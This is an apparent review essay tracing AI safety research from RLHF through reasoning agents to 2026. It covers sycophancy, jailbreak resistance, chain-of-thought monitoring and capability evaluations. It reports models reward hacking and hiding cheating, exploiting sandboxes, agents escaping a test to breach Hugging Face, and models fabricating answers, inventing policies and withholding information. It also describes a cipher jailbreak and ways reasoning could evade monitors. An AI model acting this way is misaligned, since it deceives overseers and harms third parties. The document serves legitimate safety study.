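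A reward model needed about 2,000 comparisons before it did much better than chance. The penalty for drifting from the original model acted like stopping the training early and did not raise the true score for a given amount of drift, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

DPO did not solve overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's preferences are used in place of the true score. Researchers are still working out how overoptimization depends on the amount of preference data, a question Gao and colleagues had left open. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes accurate scaling laws as an eventual goal.

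### Sycophancy

People's judgements can also be systematically wrong. Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to seek approval in unwanted ways, for example by agreeing with a user's mistake. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The researchers asked factual questions and replied to the answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When users suggested a wrong answer, even tentatively, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

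To look for the cause, they tested the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They gave it 266 common misconceptions, each with a truthful answer and a persuasive false one that agreed with the user. It preferred the false answer to a brief correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred the truthful answer if that answer also explained the mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions it still chose the false one 45% of the time. Crowd workers, who had no way to check facts, also chose the truthful answer less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

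Human feedback was probably only part of the cause of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found some sycophancy before reinforcement learning began, and found that picking answers with the preference model reduced some forms of it. More recent evidence points to training after the initial text-prediction stage. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured 13 versions of open models at different stages. The tendency to drop a correct answer when a user objects was largely absent from models trained only to predict text, but present in every version with further training. The problem was still common in open models three years after researchers had carefully measured it.

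### Supervising a stronger model

RLHF assumes that people can tell good answers from bad ones. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied what might happen when they can't, for example when a model writes a million lines of complicated code. They used a small model in place of the human supervisor:

1. Train a small model on correct labels for a task and measure its accuracy.
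2. Train a large model on the small model's labels, mistakes included.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels, to see how well it could do.
4. Compute the share of the gap that the large model recovered:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

If the small model scores 60%, and the large model scores 75% when trained on the small model's labels and 90% when trained on correct labels, then training on the small model's labels has recovered half of the 30-point gap.

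Large models did better than their supervisors on almost every task. When a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4 on standard language tasks, GPT-4 recovered nearly 80% of the performance gap between the two models, once the training also rewarded it for confidence in its own answers. But on the task closest to RLHF, predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer, large models usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

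The experiment's results may also be too optimistic. The large models had been trained on a great deal of human-level text, whereas superhuman knowledge might be harder to draw out. Human mistakes may also be easier for them to imitate than a small model's. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) traces the main limits, in a theoretical analysis, to the supervisor's quality and the training objective. It recommends against training too long on weak labels, because the strong model starts to copy their errors. Burns and colleagues had seen this when the gap between the two models was large.

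### How long safeguards held

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, and some add systems that monitor conversations. The UK AI Security Institute compared two leading models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, measuring how long experts needed to defeat the safeguards against biological misuse across a wide range of requests. Experts needed 10 minutes for the earlier model and over 7 hours for the later one.

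This was a big improvement, but the experts eventually succeeded against every system they had tested by December 2025. Defenses were often much weaker against other kinds of misuse and in models with public weights. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* announced an automated technique that works even against the best-defended systems.

Results from July 2026 are more encouraging for some companies. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, compares the cost of bypassing the safeguards of four leading models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack FAR.AI tried, and it found no general way past their safeguards for less than an estimated $14,000. Attacks succeeded against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The costs differed more than a hundredfold across the four models.

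The UK institute attributes good safeguards mainly to the effort that companies put in. It found almost no relationship between a model's score on a difficult science test and its resistance to attack, so capability does not explain the differences among the four companies. Time alone does not explain them either, since all four had years to work on safeguards.

### Leicht's argument about plateaus

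Leicht wrote in August 2024, a month before o1-preview, that a plateau would make it harder to argue for caution. Policymakers may relax if they see few striking advances. Companies may press for fewer rules to restart progress, and earlier warnings may start to look like false alarms.

Meanwhile, chips get cheaper and more people build AI into their work. When progress resumes, this hardware overhang lets developers scale up a new design quickly, and its early faults reach far more people than ChatGPT's did. Leicht asks readers to imagine that language models had arrived when computing power was 100 times cheaper. Existing safety methods might not suit the new design either, so the risk could be greatest right after people have become least cautious. Leicht therefore advises governments to build expertise that will be useful however AI develops, and warns advocates against overconfident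 predictions.

The record of the GPT-4 period does not show much complacency:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic published its safety framework |
| November 2023 | The UK founded its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute |
| December 2023 | OpenAI published its safety framework |
| February 2024 | The UK institute reported that it had begun testing models before release |
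| April 2024 | The UK and US institutes agreed to test models together |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind published its safety framework |
| August 2024 | The EU's AI Act came into force |

The UK AI Security Institute had more than 30 technical staff by May 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report*. Leicht wanted governments to build this kind of capacity.

However, the period is a weak test of the argument. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were still recent, and institutions often take a year or more to respond to a shock. The EU had proposed its law in 2021, before either was released. A longer plateau might have had the effect Leicht feared. The clearest political retreat came in January 2025, when President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, but progress was speeding up by then, and an election caused the retreat.

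In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, an alignment researcher expects language models to level off but would still like dangerous AI to arrive later, because safety work is making "slow but steady progress".

The evidence for an overhang is mixed. Developers kept increasing the computing power they used for training, so few resources can have been idle. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, a critique of a later essay, reports that Leicht now considers the small overhang one of the reasons AI is going fairly well. The argument about adoption has held up better. OpenAI released o1-preview inside ChatGPT, which already had a very large number of users, so a new kind of model reached ordinary users immediately.

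### Dates for the three tests

Lags in this table run from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. As before, partial successes count. Training a frontier model with a method counts as use because it is a decision about how that model should behave.

| Method | Existence | Independent testing | Use in decisions about frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | March 2022 (8 months before the jump) | April 2022, when Anthropic reported similar gains; sycophancy remained | November 2022, in ChatGPT (no lag) |
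| Constitutional AI | December 2022 (1 month) | September 2023, when Google researchers found that AI feedback worked about as well as human feedback for summaries (10 months) | September 2023 (10 months); Anthropic had already used AI feedback in Claude 2 |
| DPO | May 2023 (6 months) | July 2024, at Meta (20 months) | July 2024, in Llama 3.1 (20 months) |
| Weak-to-strong training | December 2023, as a proof of concept (13 months) | Not clearly passed | No known case by December 2026 |
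| Safeguards against misuse | November 2022, as refusals in ChatGPT (no lag) | July 2026, for two of four models (3 years 8 months) | Developers relied on them long before they passed an outside test |

Preference training had much shorter lags than the defences and interpretability tools for image classifiers. Companies had a commercial reason to adopt it, because it made their products more helpful. They had less reason to fix sycophancy, which users often like.

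### What carried over to reasoning models

Most of this work still applied after the next capability jump, because developers added reasoning to the existing training process without replacing it. Reasoning models still needed training to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Training on written principles also carried over. In deliberative alignment, OpenAI teaches reasoning models to think through written safety rules before they answer.

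The institutions carried over too. The UK and US institutes tested o1 together before its full release and published their results in December 2024.

The unsolved problems also remained. Reasoning models get much of their reward from answers that a computer can check, which avoids the need for a learned reward in mathematics and programming. But a correct final answer does not show that the model reached it honestly, and code can pass its tests without doing what the user wanted.

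## Reasoning models and agents, 2024 to 2026

Capability has risen faster since o1 than it did in the GPT-4 period, so safety researchers have had no slower period in which to study reasoning models. Developers have also turned these models into agents, which use tools and take many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. An agent that misbehaves can delete files or attack other computers, while a chat model can only write something harmful.

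### Training on answers that a computer can check

A program can check an answer in mathematics by comparing it with the known one, and can check code by running it against tests. The Chinese company DeepSeek used such checks to train R1, an open reasoning model from January 2025, roughly as follows:

1. Give the model a problem and have it write a group of attempts, each with its working.
2. Check only the final answers. A correct one earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0.
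3. Compare each attempt's reward with the average for the group.
4. Adjust the weights to make the better attempts more likely, including their working, and the worse ones less likely.

The comparison in step 3 is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, r̄ is the group's average and s is its standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.25 and s is about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

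DeepSeek first gave R1 thousands of examples of long reasoning to imitate, but reinforcement learning can produce long reasoning without them, as it did in a sister model, R1-Zero. Attempts in which a model tries a second approach or catches its own mistake tend to succeed more often, so training strengthens those habits. Chua and Evans (2025) note in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* that R1 learned in this way to express uncertainty, go back over mistakes and compare strategies.

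The same procedure also reinforces cheating, usually called reward hacking. Suppose a model solves a hard programming task honestly in 1 of 100 attempts, and in another 4 it alters the tests so that any code passes. All five attempts receive the same reward, so four-fifths of the reinforcement goes to cheating. Honest success is rarer on harder tasks, so cheating's share can be even larger.

Cheating is common in finished models too. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 frontier models 23 cybersecurity tasks that required finding a hidden piece of text. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the time, but only 26.1% without cheating. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answer from the testing system's own files. The UK AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cyber tasks in July 2026. All five cheated, and most did not admit it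 when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

This appears to affect more than test scores. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reports that Anthropic researchers found in August 2026 that models which had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI found a safety use for long reasoning almost immediately. Ordinary safety training shows a model many examples of good and bad answers and leaves it to work out the rules. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used on o1, teaches the model the text of the rules. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the training:

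1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Give a reasoning model requests that raise safety questions, along with the relevant safety rules, and have it reason about the rules before it answers. A reward model that can see the rules filters the results.
3. Delete the rules from the prompts, then train the model from step 1 to produce the same reasoning and answers. It now has to recall the rules, because the prompt no longer contains them.
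4. Continue with reinforcement learning, using the same reward model to score the answers.

People write the rules but don't have to write or label any answers. In Constitutional AI, by contrast, the written principles help produce the training data, and the model never learns the principles themselves.

One of OpenAI's examples is a request written in a simple substitution cipher. The user asked how to take website payments that the police could not trace, and told the model not to print the decoded message. o1 decoded the request in its reasoning, recognized the cipher as a trick, reviewed the policy on helping people break the law, and refused.

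Safety training often makes a model refuse harmless requests as well, so a fair test has to measure both kinds of mistake. OpenAI (2024) compared o1 with GPT-4o in o1's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| No unsafe answer to standard harmful requests | 99% | 100% |
| No unsafe answer to difficult harmful requests | 71% | 92% |
| Answers harmless requests that look harmful | 92% | 94% |
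| No unsafe answer to requests with images | 99% | 96% |
| Answers harmless requests with images | 48% | 96% |

On text, o1 gave fewer unsafe answers than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests. With images, it gave slightly more unsafe answers but no longer refused half of the harmless requests. It was also harder to trick into breaking its instructions. When a system message told the model to act as a maths tutor and not give away the solution, o1 resisted users' tricks 95% of the time, compared with 33% for GPT-4o.

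The company ran these tests itself, and o1 differed from GPT-4o in many ways, so the results can't show how much of the improvement came from deliberative alignment. Outside researchers soon tried the idea on other models. *STAR-1* (April 2025) used safety policies for eight categories of harm. It had R1 reason through 41,000 requests, each paired with the matching policy, and built a training set of only about 1,000 examples for open reasoning models. A year later, *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* traced unsafe behaviour in models trained this way back to the base model, which suggests that the method does not fully replace what a model learned earlier.

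### Whether written reasoning shows what drives an answer

Deliberative alignment works only if the written reasoning affects the answer. Supervisors who read a model's reasoning for signs of trouble need something more, which is that the reasoning mentions whatever drove the answer. Researchers call such reasoning faithful. Chua and Evans tested one aspect of it:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
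2. Ask again with a cue added, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the answer that the cue suggests.
4. Have another model judge whether the reasoning says that the cue influenced the choice. Repeating the cue is not enough.

The table gives the share of switched answers for which the reasoning acknowledged the cue.

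| Cue | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini reasoning model | Qwen reasoning model | Best non-reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 59% | 68% | 47% | 13% |
| A black square that marked the right answer in earlier examples | 25% | 35% | 17% | 3% |
| A long argument for one option | 34% | 47% | 16% | 2% |
| An answer inserted as if the model had already given it | 6% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?" | Near 0% | Near 0% | Near 0% | Near 0% |

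DeepSeek's non-reasoning model, which has the same base model as R1, mentioned the professor only 7% of the time. R1's large improvement came from training that nobody had designed to make reasoning more faithful. Chua and Evans suspect that reward models were part of the problem. A reward model for a chat model scores the reasoning along with the answer, and people may prefer a smooth explanation to an admission that the model followed a professor. When the researchers had GPT-4o act as a reward model, it strongly favored the unfaithful responses. R1's main training rewarded correct answers regardless of the reasoning.

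Despite the improvement, the models still often failed to mention what had influenced their answers. None of them reliably explained that they were giving in to the user on the last question in the table, which Sharma and colleagues had used to expose sycophancy. In some cases the cue may not have caused the unexplained switch, since models also change answers about 1–5% of the time for no particular reason, compared with 10–30% when a cue affects them. The tasks were also artificial, and an influence that takes one sentence to mention may be unlike a plan that takes pages of reasoning.

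OpenAI had already tried reading the reasoning for signs of deception. It used GPT-4o to monitor 102,443 responses, and the monitor flagged 180 of them, or 0.17%. In about half of these, the model had invented a policy and withheld information because of it. In 43 cases, the model made something up and showed awareness of this in its reasoning. The monitor was 92% accurate on a small set of known cases. If it had wrongly flagged 8% of honest responses in the main test, it would have flagged more than 8,000. Either the known cases were unusually hard or many of the monitor's errors were missed deceptions, so the true rate could be higher than 0.17%.

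### Why readable reasoning could be lost

In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other organisations argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) that readable reasoning is a safety benefit worth protecting. Part of the case rests on the transformer's design. For each word, information passes through the layers from first to last. The model can feed a result from a late layer back into an early one only by writing a word and reading it. A long enough series of reasoning steps must therefore pass through the text, and because models learn from human writing, people can usually follow that text.

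Models may also write out their thoughts when they don't need to, but training could remove this habit. Korbak and colleagues put more trust in the written reasoning on tks that a model cannot do without it. They expect many of the most severe harms, such as sabotage that avoids detection, to require enough planning that the model must write it out. Even then, a model might write only the innocent part of a plan.

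They describe four ways in which developers could lose the benefit:

- More reinforcement learning on checkable answers could move the reasoning away from ordinary English, because a private shorthand earns the same reward.
- Training the reasoning to look safe or stay short could make it a worse record of how the model decides. Deliberative alignment trains on written reasoning in step 3, although such training might also make the reasoning safer.
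- Rewarding answers that look good can change the reasoning indirectly, because the same weights produce both.
- A new architecture could let a model reason at length in its internal activations, with no need for text.

The last possibility clearly shows how transfer can fail, since a design change could remove the written reasoning that monitors read. A milder version has already begun within the current architecture, as recent models solve harder problems without written reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) acknowledges that this casts doubt on the method's future, but reports that training specifically for informative reasoning makes models easier to monitor. Nobody yet knows how well that gain survives further training or a model that tries to evade the monitor.

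For now, outside testers use models' written reasoning. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it gave METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, ten business days of access with the model's reasoning visible. METR (2026) published its findings in the model's system card.

### Faults that developers reduced between models

A sandbox is an isolated environment meant to keep an agent from reaching anything outside it. Anthropic tests whether its models will exploit a sandbox that it has deliberately weakened. Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. The figure was 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, released in November, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*.

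Most of that reduction took about three and a half months, and capability kept improving during that time. METR had found that Mythos 5 solved some software tasks that no earlier public model had solved in its tests. It judged Mythos 5.2 to be substantially better on tasks with checkable results than Fable 5.1, which was itself newer than Mythos 5.

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which provides an outside measure of cheating. Gray Swan runs agents through 25 ordinary work scenarios, which it keeps private so that developers can't train on them. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a scenario in which an agent must free up space in shared file storage. One agent deleted a file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

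| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least. The results show that a developer can train a very capable agent that seldom cheats on tasks like these, and that many developers had not done so by the end of 2026. Release dates don't explain the differences, because Google DeepMind's two Gemini 4 models came out within a week of each other and one cheated more than twice as often as the other. As with safeguards against misuse, much seems to depend on what each company does in training.

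### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents escaped the environment of a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had asked them to attack it. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents also tried to hack the system grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei believes a more capable group with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. He adds that similar, less severe incidents have happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

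In August, Stokel-Walker reported that Anthropic and OpenAI agents had taken unauthorised actions online during a British evaluation (*Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*).

People could take the events of 2026 as evidence that safety work doesn't need a plateau. Anthropic cut a serious fault by more than 90% between June and September. In July, OpenAI's agents caused the worst known incident. Four months later, the company released the model with the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test. Faster development may even help, because each new model is a chance to deploy a correction.

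The other reading is that developers repair the faults their tests reveal and leave the rest. Several results from the same year support it:

- Earlier audits of the cybersecurity benchmark that Kouremetis used had found cheating in 0.3% of logs and in 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis found it in 37.1% of successful runs. Newer models may cheat more, but people had also treated the scores as sound without looking closely.
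- When Kouremetis told models not to cheat and threatened them with failure, cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. The cheating that remained shifted from web searches towards probing the testing system, and four models cheated more under some of the warnings.
- Anthropic's own results for Opus 5.5 were mixed. The model did better than its predecessor in long conversations about biological weapons and worse in those about surveillance and influence operations, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model.

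The sandbox figure is less certain than it looks, because suspicion of being tested appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's outputs than in those of other recent Claude models.

Groups of agents are probably the most important gap. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. On a new problem with no record of teammates' work, 70% of agents cheated if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had seen an empty record. A low cheating rate for one agent, which is what Gray Swan measures, is therefore weak evidence about how a group like the one that broke into Hugging Face will behave.

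Testing can also come too late to prevent harm. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, pointed out after the breach that a capable misaligned model can do damage during training or internal tests, as Axios reports in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the assessed risk of misalignment causing catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

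Both readings fit the evidence because they concern different parts of the delay. A fault can be quick to fix once somebody has found and measured it, but finding it can take much longer. The Hugging Face breach came 22 months after o1, as long as the gap between ChatGPT and o1. Steady capability growth makes faults harder to find, because agents that can do more can also fail in more ways.

### Dates for the three tests

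Lags run from OpenAI's announcement of o1 in September 2024, and partial successes count. The last row covers two related faults. The published rates show that the behaviour became rarer, but not which training method was responsible.

| Method | Existence | Independent testing | Use in decisions about frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberative alignment | December 2024 (lag of 3 months) | April 2025, on open models (7 months) | December 2024, in o1 (3 months), before outsiders had tested it |
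| Monitoring written reasoning | December 2024 (3 months) | Partly passed: in January 2025, reasoning models revealed more than chat models but still left out much of what drove their answers (4 months) | September 2026 at the latest, in METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 (2 years) |
| Training agents not to cheat or leave a sandbox | September 2026, for the sandbox fault (2 years) | December 2026, for cheating by single agents (2 years 3 months); not passed for groups, in which Vaid found that cheating spread | November 2026, in GPT-6.2 Astra and Mythos 5.2 (2 years 2 months) |

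## Testing what models can do, 2018 to 2026

Researchers found most of the faults described in the last section by testing for them. Tests have an advantage over most of the methods described so far, because researchers can give the same test to any model that accepts text, whatever its architecture or training. Evaluation methods therefore tend to carry over across capability jumps, but individual tests become less informative as models improve. Once every leading model passes a test, the test can no longer rank them or show that they lack a dangerous ability. Evaluation can catch up and then fall behind again within a single consolidation phase.

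### How long benchmarks stayed informative

GLUE, from 2018, combined nine language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. SuperGLUE followed a year later with harder ones. MMLU has nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school mathematics to law. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer even with a search engine. Mathematicians wrote the problems in FrontierMath, and its hardest tier is close to research level. In ARC-AGI-3, a model plays small games without being given the rules.

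*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of 60 benchmarks, notes that researchers have no agreed definition of saturation. It calls a benchmark saturated when scores no longer reliably separate the best models. That point is hard to date for older tests, so the table instead gives the month when a model first matched the usual human comparison score or, in the last two rows, came close to full marks.

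| Benchmark | Release | Milestone | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | April 2018 | June 2019 | 14 months |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | January 2021 | 20 months |
| MMLU | September 2020 | December 2023 | 3 years 3 months |
| GPQA | November 2023 | September 2024 | 10 months |
| FrontierMath, hardest tier | July 2025 | September 2026 | 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | September 2026 | 6 months |

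OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026, as Latent.Space (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra*.

The tests' useful lifetimes don't shrink steadily, but people had to make the tests much harder for them to last even this long. Crowd workers set the human score on GLUE, while GPQA needed people with doctorates. GPQA stopped being informative with the jump to reasoning models, when o1 overtook the experts. FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3 stopped being informative during the present consolidation phase. The CIFAR-10 test of adversarial robustness is still informative after nine years, because defences have improved slowly.

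Saturation can be good news, since it may mean that models have solved the task. It may also mean that companies trained their models on the benchmark, as Cisco's chief AI scientist, Amin Karbasi, suggested to Axios. Either way, researchers can no longer use the test to find the limits of what a model can do.

### How METR's time horizon works

Benchmark scores have no natural unit. A model that goes from 40% to 60% has improved, but the numbers give little idea of what work it can now do. In March 2025, METR introduced the time horizon, which measures a task's difficulty by how long a person needs for it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

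1. Hire skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks as fast as they can. For each task, take the geometric mean of the successful times. If there is no reliable time, use an estimate.
2. Give the same tasks to an AI agent, six times each, and check the runs for cheating.
3. Fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
4. Find the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

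The curve has the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 2 hours and β is 1, the predicted success rate is 67% for one-hour tasks and 33% for four-hour tasks. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which would be 30 minutes in this example.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, though people often misread it as the time an agent can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they can do. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so the horizon doesn't imply a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed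 results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the task, and someone who already knew the project would often be faster.

### What happened when models reached the longest tasks

METR's time-horizon method needs tasks that models fail as well as tasks that they pass. In February 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval ran from about 5 to 66 hours because few tasks remained that the model usually failed. Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy."

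Forecasts went out of date just as quickly. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, expected the longest time horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours. By early March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) considered her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative.

The longest tasks had the weakest data. METR added more of them in January, but only 5 of the 31 long tasks had measured human times (METR, 2026). In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and older models' by less. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

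Adding longer tasks takes a lot of work. Having two people each attempt 50 tasks of 32 hours takes 3,200 hours of specialist time. Even then, if horizons double every four months, tasks four times as long as the current horizon give testers only eight more months.

METR published an extended version in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and time horizons still double roughly every 3.6 months, as Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. Most of the human completion times in the new version are estimates.

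Outside checks support the trend more than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

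Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, then climbs steadily for longer tasks. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

Most tasks in the original suite have answers that a computer can check, and reinforcement learning improves this kind of work most. METR's November update added tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. The best recent attempts were "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year before, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

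The gap looks even larger in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used data that OpenAI and Google published about tasks inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the time horizon was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's measure were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

These results contradict the common reading of a horizon as the length of job an AI can take over, but not METR's measurements, since METR has itself warned that its tasks are cleaner than real work. It is usually safer to overestimate a model than to underestimate it. And some dangerous work is easy to check, since an agent breaking into a computer can tell whether it got in.

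Models still have room to improve on tests based on real jobs. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and no model met Epoch's standard for its employees.

Researchers can also measure how much a model helps people. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and asked them to make a training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This kind of test has no maximum score, but every comparison takes many hours of skilled people's time.

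### Tests of dangerous capabilities

Some tests ask whether a model could help to cause a catastrophe, for example by guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. The safety frameworks that companies began to publish in September 2023 connect these tests to release decisions, roughly as follows:

1. The company names a dangerous ability and sets a threshold for it.
2. Testers choose tasks that a model above the threshold should be able to do.
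3. They give the model tools and try hard to get its best performance, because a careless attempt would underestimate it.
4. If the model still fails, the company can argue that it is below the threshold and release it with ordinary safeguards.
5. If the model passes, the company adds stronger safeguards, restricts the release, or looks for other evidence that the ability is missing.

Step 4 works only with tasks that models fail, so saturation undermines it directly.

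Outside organisations also run such tests. The UK AI Security Institute tests models in areas such as cyber security, biology, chemistry and autonomous behaviour, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). METR assessed GPT-5 before its release in August 2025 and used AI to review the model's reasoning, which helped to show that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions also made METR more confident that the results were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

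In February 2026, Anthropic ran out of tests it could use to show that a model was below its threshold for AI that automates AI research. Its earlier models had failed those tests, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of them. The company therefore asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully replace an entry-level remote colleague. They said no, and Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold.

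By July, the company had redefined the threshold in its policy to depend on the speed of progress, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The threshold now requires the company to observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as a plausible cause.

No benchmark can determine whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, so METR spent months investigating inside the company. Cotra, who did not work on the investigation, concluded from its public findings that Anthropic already had. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had crossed the threshold, because of what it expected from future models.

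A survey of staff or an investigation with privileged access is harder for other people to check than a benchmark, though it may well give the right answer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

### Less time and less access

Some testers told Axios in July 2026 that companies were giving them only days with a new model before its release, down from weeks. A time-horizon evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks. The thousand or so runs could finish in about a day, but METR also has to set up the model, repair broken tasks and review suspicious runs by hand.

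Outside testers often share one connection to the model, with a usage cap. Harder tests also cost more. One client asked the evaluation company EquiStamp for a tougher cybersecurity benchmark that would require models to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said that buying information about a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that the Russian and North Korean governments bid for the same information.

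Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributes much of this to companies giving access voluntarily, which means testers have to stay on good terms with them. Longer gaps between releases would give testers more time but would do less to improve access, which companies could improve at any speed of development.

### Models that recognise tests

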